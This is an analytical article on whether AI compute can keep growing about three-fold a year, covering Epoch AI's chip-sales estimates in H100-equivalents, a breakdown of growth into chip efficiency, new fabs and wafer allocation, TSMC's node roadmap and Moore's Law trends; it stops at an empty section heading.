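# Can AI compute keep growing three-fold a year? Better chips, new fabs and wafer supply to 2030

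## What AI compute is and how fast it is growing

AI compute is the total processing capacity of chips built for artificial intelligence, counted in operations per second. Developers use it for training, which sets the billions of numbers inside a model by running it over large amounts of data and correcting its errors, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Compute is also developers' largest expense. Chips and the time to run them account for 54% to 62% of all spending at the leading AI companies whose spending can be broken down, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development through public databases, and its estimates of chip sales are probably the most complete published.

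Since 2022 the supply of AI compute has grown about three-fold a year. Four more years at that pace would multiply it 81-fold. Nearly all of the hardware has to pass through the factories of one company in Taiwan and of its few suppliers, so how long the growth can last depends largely on manufacturing.

### From design file to data centre

Nvidia designs the B200, which it began shipping in late 2024, but does not manufacture it. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer and produces a set of files describing the chip's physical layout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Other companies share the design work with partners. Google sets the overall architecture of its AI chip, the TPU, and Broadcom handles the physical design and the manufacturing orders. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, develops the Trainium with help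 from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

Nvidia sends its design files to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes nearly all leading AI chips in its fabs, the factories that process silicon into chips. The main exception is Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC. TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across, and builds transistors and wiring on it layer by layer. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, a process called EUV lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this.

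A node is a generation of manufacturing process. TSMC's nodes include, from older to newer, N5, N3, N2, A16 and A14. The B200 uses a variant of N5, while Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 use N3. Analysts call wafers from the newest nodes "leading-edge", but some set the cutoff at 7 nanometres and others at 5 or 3, so a count of leading-edge wafers means little unless the cutoff is given.

TSMC cuts each finished wafer into dies, which are rectangular pieces of processed silicon. A wafer holds dozens of usable AI dies, and one B200 contains two. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC then joins the dies and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Its main method is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

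Epoch AI's work on supply constraints estimates that logic dies (the processor, as opposed to the memory) are fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. Its other estimates for logic are shorter. The *Methodology* for its data on chip components uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and the *FAQ* for the same data uses 12. The estimates differ partly because they start at different points in production. The 10 weeks run from the completed wafer, because TSMC reports its revenue when wafers ship. The wafer then spends one to four weeks in testing and dicing, and its dies spend about eight more in packaging, assembly and final tests.

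The B200 still has to be built into a larger system before it can be used. Most go into racks of 72 that work almost as one machine, with one ordinary processor for every two AI chips. Nvidia sells some of its chips in complete servers, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build servers with most of the rest. A data centre operator then has to install the equipment. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between delivery and the first income from its hardware; by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. So a wafer that leaves the fab in April may not add to working capacity until late summer, or November in a slow case. Chips can also sit in a warehouse for reasons unrelated to engineering. Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, probably for Chinese buyers whose purchases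 still needed export approval.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in strength for a plain headcount. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the institute converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means dense 8-bit operations per second. The chip multiplies and adds numbers stored in 8 bits, a precision that the leading labs now widely use for both training and inference. A TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. In Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table, a B200 counts as about 2.5, the older A100 as 0.32, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened to sell in China, as 0.15. By the end of 2025 the large designers had shipped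 roughly 20 million chips, whose combined capacity also happened to be about 20 million H100e.

Chip designers rarely disclose how many chips they sell, so outsiders have to estimate sales from revenue. For Nvidia, the institute takes the AI computing revenue that the company reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using remarks on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for instance, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. At a price near $37,000 per chip, that is about 300,000 chips, or 750,000 H100e.

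Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data includes one good outside check. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's revenue model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is decent agreement for a method based on press reports of prices, but the model is slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, and Epoch has not found out why.

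The other designers' chips are harder to estimate. For Google, the institute infers spending on TPUs from what Broadcom tells investors, then divides it by a price estimated from the cost of parts plus Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. The Amazon estimate is the weakest. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026, new figures from Amazon cut the estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Two months earlier, new assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying had raised the estimated capacity of all TPUs by 36%. Errors of this size matter a great deal when comparing companies, but less for the world total, because Nvidia makes up more than 60% of it. The cut to the Trainium2 estimate came to about 0.7 million H100e, under 4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

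Most of the 90% intervals on the individual estimates span a factor of two, about 1.5 in either direction. Growth rates are more certain than that suggests, because an error that inflates every year by the same proportion cancels out in the ratio between years. Errors that change over time do not cancel, and the data have come to cover more of the market. They start in 2022 for Nvidia and late that year for Google, but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that these last three made up less than 10% of production in early 2024 and considers the effect on the growth rate minimal. But in its own January table, they account for about a quarter of the H100e sold in the first quarter of 2024. Some of the measured growth between 2023 and 2024 is therefore probably due to wider coverage.

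### Three growth rates that seem to disagree

Much of the confusion about how fast AI compute is growing comes from mixing up the total AI compute in existence (the stock) with the amount the industry adds in a quarter or a year (the flow).

The best-known figure for growth in AI compute is 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI presents this as growth in total available capacity, but strictly it is the growth rate of sales, because Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100 equivalents sold each quarter. The interval is based on how widely the quarters scatter around that line and leaves out most of the uncertainty in the sales estimates.

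A single long-run growth rate also obscures a slowdown after 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly six-fold in 2023. That was the year after the launch of ChatGPT, when buyers rushed for the new H100. The January table shows sales rising from about 90,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to about 530,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The recent rate is broadly consistent with the long-run one, since one year of six-fold growth followed by two of 2.5-fold multiplies the flow by 37.5, an average of 3.3-fold a year. Projecting 3.3-fold growth forward therefore assumes, in effect, that there will be another year like 2023.

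Then there is the stock. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it tripled during 2025, while the additions of 2025 were only 2.7 times those of 2024. Both can be true. The stock grows in a year by a factor of one plus the ratio of that year's additions to the stock at its start, and in a young industry the starting stock is small. With 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the two growth rates imply the rest of the history, and the recent pace of 2.5 gives a rough idea of 2026:

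| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Stock at year-end (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 1.7 | – |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026, if additions grow 2.5× | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |

The growth rate of the total stock of AI compute falls towards the growth rate of annual additions, and eventually matches it if additions grow at a steady rate. The tripling of the stock was therefore partly an after-effect of the 2023 boom. For the stock to keep tripling every year, additions must also triple every year, and they have not done so since 2024.

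Epoch AI finds some evidence that additions are slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the institute suggests that it may reflect a lull between generations of chips. This is plausible. Additions depend on performance density (processing speed per square millimetre of silicon), the number of wafers the fabs produce, and wafer allocation (how chipmakers divide those wafers among customers and products). Performance density tends to rise in steps, when a new generation arrives. Nvidia's last big step was from the H100 to the B200. The B300, which followed in mid-2025, has the same rating in H100e as the B200, so after that Nvidia could increase its sales of compute only by selling more chips. The next step is the Rubin generation. Nvidia reported no Rubin sales for the quarter that ended in July 2026, but had started shipping the chips by the time of the October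 estimate.

Google's chips went through such a step in the summer of 2026. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, roughly 65% more than in the second, and because the newer models are more powerful, the combined capacity of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was 2.5 times the capacity shipped in the same quarter of 2025, which the January table puts at about 0.8 million H100e, so annual growth was in line with the trend. A single quarter can overstate or understate growth, and it will take several quarters of Rubin sales to tell a temporary lull from a lasting slowdown.

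### How much there is now

The institute's most recent published world total in H100e is 20 million, at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier, often repeated count of more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that article to 8 January 2026. The two counts conflict less than they seem to, because sales stood at about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 and the last quarter, for which the data came in later, added some 4 million. The chips in the earlier count would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City. The data centres that house them need roughly double that, for cooling, networking and other uses.

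These totals count chips that designers have sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. A one-quarter delay therefore puts the number running a fifth below the number sold. A constant delay affects the growth rate much less, because it shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope.

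The count also doesn't subtract retired chips, but this has made little difference so far. The AI chips in the January table that designers sold in 2022 total under 300,000 H100e, so scrapping all of them would shrink the stock by less than 2%. Retirements would start to matter if growth became very slow.

No total for late 2026 is available, but extrapolating from the table above suggests around 50 million H100e sold by the end of that year. This estimate is at least as uncertain as the 2025 figures.

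### One lab, one training run

People also use "compute growth" for two quantities measured for individual companies. The first is the total compute of a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI's compute grew about four-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists Anthropic's spending on compute as also growing four-fold a year. A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's if the lab takes a larger share of the total, but only until there is no more share to take.

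The second is the compute used in the largest training run, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about five-fold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of four to six. The stock of AI compute is a speed, measured in operations per second, while a training run is an amount of work, measured in operations. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the entire 2025 stock of 20 million H100e, running at its rated speed, could do that many in about three and a half hours. Real runs use a small part of the stock, fall well short of the rated speed, and last for months. Developers can therefore enlarge their biggest run by using more chips, running them for longer, or giving one model a bigger share of the chips they have, without the world's supply growing at the same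 rate.

The five-fold figure is also more reliable for the years up to Grok 4 than for 2026. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, and Epoch AI has little data on such models after early 2025.

The capacity of the largest single data centre is a related measure that is better documented. Epoch AI finds from satellite images and permits that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This matches the long-run growth rate of chip sales, but it reflects how far companies concentrate their chips in one place, so the two rates need not stay the same.

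### What the yardstick leaves out

H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated arithmetic speed. A chip reaches that speed only if data arrive fast enough to keep its circuits busy, and in inference they often do not. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware must fetch from memory the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far, which grows as the text gets longer. A large model must also be split across many chips, which exchange results at every step. Memory and the links between chips can therefore limit the model's speed and leave part of the arithmetic capacity unused.

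Long texts used to be a special case but are now ordinary because of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, calling tools and rereading what they have done so far. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that such work now dominates commercial inference traffic.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates AI hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI applied the index to the sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

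Measuring compute in H100e can miss gains in useful output, as two generations of Nvidia hardware show. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e and an H200 as 1, but the B300 draws twice the power, so by this measure it is only about a quarter better per watt. Yet Nvidia reports that a rack of 72 B300s can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200s can. This is a vendor's best-case figure for one model at one required response speed, but even if the typical gain were much smaller, H100e would miss part of it. Nvidia attributes the gain partly to the fast links between the 72 chips.

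Part of this gain may be hard to repeat, because Nvidia's customers can move from small servers to 72-chip racks only once, though they may move to larger racks later. Capacity for agents could also grow and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that if current trends continue, a shortage is likely soon and will be worst for the long texts on which agents depend.

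An estimate of "AI compute growth" can be off by nearly a factor of two in a single year if it uses the wrong measure for the purpose. The 2.6-fold figure is too low for someone who wants to know how many agents the world can run. H100e are still the better unit for questions about manufacturing, because the amount of arithmetic a chip can do depends fairly directly on its silicon area and process node. Measured in H100e, additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, already somewhat short of three-fold.

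## Splitting the growth into factors

The AI compute that chipmakers add in a year is the product of three quantities:

new AI compute = performance per area of silicon × leading-edge wafers made × share of those wafers going to AI

All the wafers have the same area, so the number of wafers measures the amount of silicon. If a wafer yields 60 H100e, the world's fabs make 10 million leading-edge wafers a year, and 2% of those become AI chips, then the fabs add 60 × 10 million × 0.02 = 12 million H100e that year. These round numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. Multiplying the result by a lab's share of AI chips gives that lab's compute. Multiplying again by the share of chips a training run uses and by the run's duration gives the compute for that run.

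The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't show what limits growth. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory, packaging, electricity and money, but a shortage of any of these can hold back one of its factors. For example, if TSMC cannot package more AI chips, it has little reason to process more AI wafers, and the third factor stops rising.

### Why growth rates multiply

Suppose that in the following year the compute from each wafer rises 1.35-fold to 81 H100e, the number of wafers the fabs make rises 1.14-fold to 11.4 million, and AI's share of them rises 1.45-fold to 2.9%. The additions then come to about 26.8 million H100e, or 2.23 times the year before (1.35 × 1.14 × 1.45). That is an increase of 123%, while adding the three percentage increases (35, 14 and 45) would give only 94%. The sum is too low because the extra wafers also carry the better chips.

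Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add up to the logarithm of total growth, and each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by that sum. The natural logarithm of 1.35 is 0.30 and that of 3 is 1.10, so a factor growing 1.35-fold a year accounts for 27% of three-fold growth. That factor alone would take about 3.7 years to triple compute.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years. Its hardware supplement, by Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, has the world's stock of AI compute growing from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That is roughly 2.25-fold a year, which Dean splits into 1.35 from more efficient chips and 1.65 from making more of them. (The product is 2.23, rounded up.)

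The 1.35-fold yearly gain in performance per unit of area continues a historical trend, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's plans. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and Dean expected the main Rubin chip, three years later, to perform 6 × 10¹⁵. But the Rubin chip would contain about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of area would grow by a factor of 6/2.4 = 2.5 over three years, or about 1.36 a year.

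The 1.65 is growth in the total area of AI silicon. Dean derived it from packaging and memory, which were in short supply. TSMC had announced plans to expand advanced packaging 1.6-fold a year through 2026, but it had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024, so Dean guessed that it would beat its plans and double capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make, and got about 1.65. For memory he also guessed that capacity would double each year, and divided by 1.2 because manufacturers were moving to taller stacks. He did not base the figure on wafers, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 production in 2023 and could take far more. He expected wafers to become the limit only after 2027, when growth in chip production would fall to about 1.25-fold a year.

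For the leading AI company, Dean adds a third factor, the company's share of the world's compute, which rises 1.5-fold a year. This brings the company's compute growth to about 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI represents the leading company in his projection, and its share rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027.

The same three numbers appear in a debate about training runs. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) put the growth of the largest training systems at 3.55-fold a year. A comment under it, from someone whose model has the same factors as Dean's, offers 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5 as a supply-side account of that figure. The 1.5 is growth in the share of the world's chips used by one training run. The comment's formula also has a term for the length of the run, but its result of 3.4 holds that length constant. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports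 that the length of the ten largest training runs grew 1.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Multiplying 3.4 by 1.4 gives 4.8, close to the five-fold growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures.

The factor of 1.5 looks high for the recent past. OpenAI's compute grew about 16-fold over 2024 and 2025 together, while the world's stock of compute grew about 12-fold, so OpenAI's share rose only about 1.2-fold a year.

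### Dividing up three-fold growth

Dean's 1.65 combines two things that the identity keeps apart, namely more leading-edge wafers and a larger share of them for AI. An outside figure for new capacity can separate them. The industry association SEMI expects the world's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below to grow about 14% a year from 2024 to 2028, and Dean's own assumption for TSMC's N5 and N3 lines was similar, at 15%. Dividing 1.65 by 1.14 leaves about 1.45 for reallocation, meaning existing capacity that switches to AI. Set against three-fold growth, the factors look like this:

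| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of three-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 1.35× | 0.30 | 27% |
| New capacity | 1.14× | 0.13 | 12% |
| Reallocation to AI | 1.45× | 0.37 | 34% |
| Unexplained | 1.35× | 0.30 | 27% |
| Total | 3.00× | 1.10 | 100% |

New fabs contribute the least and reallocation of wafers to AI the most. This makes the trend hard to sustain, because AI's share of wafers cannot exceed 100%. According to the comment under Nesov's post, AI's share of TSMC's leading nodes was 5% to 10%. If that share starts at 10% and grows 1.45-fold a year, it reaches 100% in about six years. Growth would become difficult well before then, since phones and PCs need chips too.

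The unexplained part is as large as the contribution of better chips, but its size depends heavily on the growth rate used. It is a factor of 1.12, or 13% of the total, for the 2.5-fold growth in additions since 2024, and a factor of 1.48, or 33%, for the 3.3-fold average since 2022. A good part of it therefore comes from the boom of 2023, which Dean's factors were never meant to cover.

The split between new capacity and reallocation is also less clear than the table suggests. Reallocation is what remains after dividing by 1.14, so it includes everything else that raises AI silicon output, such as using idle machinery. Dean cites reports that TSMC's N5 and N3 lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Filling a line from 70% to 100% raises its output by 43% without building a fab or taking wafers from other customers, though a chipmaker can do this only once.

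The split also depends on which wafers count as leading-edge. SEMI sets the cutoff at 7 nm. TSMC plans to expand its newest capacity, for N2 and A16, by 70% a year between 2026 and 2028. If capacity grew by a factor of 1.70, the same 1.65 growth in AI wafers would imply that AI's share was falling slightly. Moving the cutoff changes the two factors in opposite directions but doesn't change their product, as long as all AI wafers still count as leading-edge. The combined 46% for new capacity and reallocation is therefore more reliable than the separate 12% and 34%.

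### Checking against TSMC's wafer count

TSMC has published a figure for that product. At a symposium in May 2026, it projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026 (Lee 2026, *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*). That is growth of about 1.8-fold a year, somewhat faster than Dean's 1.65.

Using 1.82 instead of 1.65 for annual wafer growth lowers the unexplained share of three-fold growth from 27% to 18%. Multiplying 1.82 by 1.35, the annual growth in performance per wafer, gives 2.46, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measures since 2024. Some of this agreement is luck, because the periods differ. Sales of AI compute have grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which divided by 1.82 implies that performance per wafer grew about 1.8-fold a year, far above 1.35.

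The figure is high for at least two reasons. First, Nvidia was still selling mostly A100s in 2022, and the H100 that replaced them is about three times as fast, though its die is no larger. That was an unusually big step, and it came near the start of the period. Second, the sales data have wider coverage from 2024 on, which exaggerates the growth.

TSMC's figure is also for demand, which can grow faster than output when chips are scarce. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, estimated that the company's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced-node capacity falls 'about three times short' of AI demand*. In the extreme case where TSMC met all the demand for AI wafers in 2022 but only a third of it in 2026, output would have risen 3.7-fold over the four years, or just 1.4-fold a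 year. Performance per wafer would then have had to grow about 2.4-fold a year to match the chip sales, which is very hard to believe.

It seems more likely that the 11-fold figure is close to the growth in wafers TSMC actually expected to make. This fits the company's forecast, in the same presentation, that its CoWoS packaging capacity would grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. That forecast is for supply, and it nearly matches the growth in AI wafers.

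### Why counting chips gives another answer

Pilz and colleagues instead split the growth of individual machines. They collected data on some 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and March 2025. The performance of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year. Both the number of chips per system and the performance of each chip grew 1.6-fold a year.

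The 1.6 for chips and Dean's 1.65 measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm Dean's figure. The number of chips in the largest systems depends both on world production and on how many chips one owner puts in one place. A chip is also a poor unit of production, because chips keep getting bigger. If the silicon in each chip grows 2.4-fold in three years, or 1.34-fold a year, then Dean's 1.65 in area and 1.35 in performance per area become about 1.23 in number of chips and 1.8 in performance per chip. The total is the same, but counting in chips attributes most of the growth to chip design instead of factories.

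Nvidia's sales show how far counts of chips and dies can diverge. According to Epoch AI's quarterly table, the company sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later. The number of chips fell by 3% while their combined capacity rose 2.9-fold, so by this count better chips account for all the growth. But most of the chips sold in 2025 were B200s and B300s, which have two dies each. The number of dies rose 1.8-fold, in line with TSMC's wafer figure, and the capacity per die rose 1.6-fold.

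Even the 1.6-fold figure overstates the improvement in chip technology, because the 2024 total includes some 270,000 H20s, which use as much silicon as H100s but are far slower. Sales of the H20 had almost stopped by the third quarter of 2025. If H20s are excluded from both years, the number of dies rose 2.4-fold and performance per die rose only 1.25-fold.

Larger packages will keep distorting chip counts. TSMC measures package size in reticles. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*, TSMC's biggest CoWoS package in mass production measures 5.5 reticles, and the company plans a 14-reticle one for 2028. Some of the added area will hold memory, so the processor silicon per package may not grow as fast as the package.

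Growth estimates also differ because they use different number formats. A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and between 2019 and 2025 developers moved from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit. The 1.6 per chip is for 16-bit arithmetic throughout. For the leading company-owned systems, Pilz and colleagues find growth of 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit operations, but 3.0-fold when they rate each system in the fastest format its chips support. The difference, about 1.1-fold a year, reflects changes in how developers use chips more than better manufacturing. It cannot explain the unexplained row in the table above, because H100-equivalents use 8-bit operations for every year.

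The choice of years also affects the measured growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the stock of Nvidia compute has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, compared with 3.3-fold for all designers' sales since 2022. The supercomputer trends also begin in 2019, so they average the boom with several slower years. They are not evidence for 2.5-fold growth in 2026, even though the number happens to be the same.

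### Counting dollars instead of wafers

Nesov's 3.55-fold growth comes from a different identity:

compute = spending × computation per dollar

Nesov assumes that computation per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, which leaves about 2.5-fold for growth in spending. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplies 73% of the growth and cheaper computation 27%, so he expects a sharp slowdown once funding stops growing. The split is similar for supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues find that the hardware cost of leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year while performance rose 2.5-fold, which implies that computation per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year. Spending accounts for 70% of the performance growth on the same scale.

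The two identities fit together, as the comments under Nesov's post point out, because computation per dollar is itself a product:

computation per dollar = computation per area of silicon × area of silicon per dollar

The first term on the right is the efficiency of chips, which also appears in the supply-side identity. The second contains all the prices, including TSMC's wafer price, the cost of memory, and Nvidia's profit. Multiplying area per dollar by dollars spent gives the area of silicon, which turns the equation back into the supply-side identity.

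The spending split hides the limits on production because one of its factors includes prices. If a shortage pushes the price of a B200 from $37,000 to $50,000, buyers who want the same number of chips spend 35% more, and the spending factor rises although the price increase has added no compute. Falling prices can likewise raise computation per dollar without increasing production. By one estimate in the thread under *Slowdown After 2028*, avoidable profit margins on chips make up at most 60% of the full cost of a training system. Eliminating them would give a buyer up to 2.5 times as much computation per dollar, equal to nearly three years of normal progress, but if the fabs were already full, they could not make 2.5 times as many wafers.

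The supply-side split doesn't account for whether anyone will fund the growth. In Dean's forecast, annual spending on AI data centres rises from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, about 1.5-fold a year. If investors pulled back, AI compute could stop growing even if fabs had spare capacity. Another reply in the thread objects that the split means little for a single company, since its fraction of the world's chips is "more like a ratio of two unrelated numbers". That is fair for a company with 2% of the supply, which can double its purchases with little effect on other buyers, but less so for one heading towards 20%. The reply also makes an exception for shares near the extremes.

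Both splits also treat their factors as independent, but chip sales pay for much of the research that makes the next chips better. A commenter in the same thread argues that if spending on chips levelled off, progress in efficiency would slow or nearly stop. The response was that new manufacturing technology takes many years to develop, so spending in the 2020s may still be improving chips in the 2030s, and that spending on AI chips has not clearly been a major driver so far. Phone makers also pay for advanced nodes and could sustain some of the research. But if the commenter is right, multiplying a lower spending factor by an unchanged 1.4 for computation per dollar would understate how much a funding slowdown reduces compute growth.

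## Moore's Law and the computation each wafer yields

Dean forecasts that the computation from each unit area of silicon will grow 1.35-fold a year. Moore's Law, which people often credit for such gains, concerns the number of components on a chip, and more components explain only part of the recent improvement in AI chips.

### One law, four trends

Moore's law was originally about both the density and the cost of components. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, set it out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each of them cheaper, but only up to a point, because a more complex chip is more likely to contain a fatal defect. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep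 doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

Ten years later, Moore, by then at Intel, attributed a factor of about 20 in the growth to larger chips, 32 to finer lines, and the remaining 100 or so to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant wasting less of the surface on wiring and insulation (Moore, 1975, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*). He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four in density, so he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version most people quote. The Computer History Museum's *1965* credits the name "Moore's Law" to Carver Mead and describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since engineers worked to keep up with it.

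People now use "Moore's Law" to mean at least four things: improvements in transistor density, cost per transistor, energy per operation, and chip performance per dollar. These used to improve together. Until about 2005, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so a denser chip used no more power per square millimetre. This is known as Dennard scaling. Then voltages nearly stopped falling, because transistors leak too much current when the voltage is very low, and packing transistors more tightly began to concentrate their heat.

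| Quantity | Rate of improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, best chips | 1.32× a year | about 1970–2020 |
| Transistor density, typical chip on TSMC's nodes | 1.07× a year | 2020–2028, partly planned |
| Cost per transistor | falls about 5% a year | 2018–2022 (7 nm to 3 nm) |
| Operations per unit of energy, leading AI chips | 1.4× a year | long-run trend to October 2024 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | 2023–2025 |

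The cost estimate comes from *Defying Moore*, in *Communications of the ACM*, and other analysts dispute the trend. The energy trend comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers both GPUs, such as Nvidia's, and Google's TPUs. For machine-learning GPUs alone, Epoch AI found that energy efficiency doubled only every three years, or grew about 26% a year.

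Performance per dollar has risen fastest, but unevenly. Epoch AI measured it by dividing the combined speed of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% interval for annual growth over the whole period is 36% to 66%.

None of these trends directly measures how much computation a wafer yields. Performance per dollar also depends on prices. Running chips more slowly usually saves energy per operation but requires more wafers for the same amount of work.

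### TSMC's nodes from N5 to A13

TSMC describes each new node by comparing it with an older one. A customer can take the improvement as higher speed at the same power or as lower power at the same speed, but not both in full. The density figures below are for a chip that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits.

| Step | Volume production of newer node | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed |
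|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | late 2023 | 1.3× | +18% | −34% |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | 1.15× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| N2 to A14 | second half of 2028 | 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.06× | – | – |

The older comparisons are from AnandTech's *TSMC's Roadmap at a Glance* and the newer ones from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). N3E is the main version of N3, and N2P is an improved N2. N2 introduced a new transistor, the nanosheet, whose gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*.

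TSMC's A16, designed for data-centre chips, moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC says A16 will be ready in 2026, but it expects customers to start volume production in 2027. In a paper at the VLSI Symposium (2026), TSMC engineers reported that A16 made a test processor core up to 10% denser than N2P did.

A14 is the larger step. TSMC (2025) announced that its logic density would be more than 20% higher than N2's, and later put the gain at 23%. A later TSMC slide, described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade*, shows a 16% speed gain and a 27% power saving. TSMC (2026) announced A13, a shrunken A14 that takes up 6% less area. It goes into production in 2029 alongside A12, which adds backside power to A14. TSMC has not published figures for A12.

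N5 entered volume production in 2020. The step from N5 to N3E took about three and a half years and raised density by about 8% a year. The step to N2 raises it by 7% a year, and the step to A14 is on course to raise it by between 6% and 7% a year. Together, the three steps multiply density by about 1.8 in eight and a half years, or 7% a year. At that pace density doubles in ten years, whereas it used to double every two and a half.

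Speed has grown at a similarly modest rate. By TSMC's figures, the ten years from N7 in 2018 to A14 in 2028 bring either 1.83 times the speed at the same power (about 6% a year) or 4.2 times the energy efficiency (about 15% a year). Transistor density grows by 7% a year, so a designer who takes the whole gain as speed gets roughly 1.13 times (1.07 × 1.06) as much computation from each square millimetre every year. The power per transistor stays the same, so the heat from each square millimetre rises with density, by 7% a year.

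### Why memory cells shrink least

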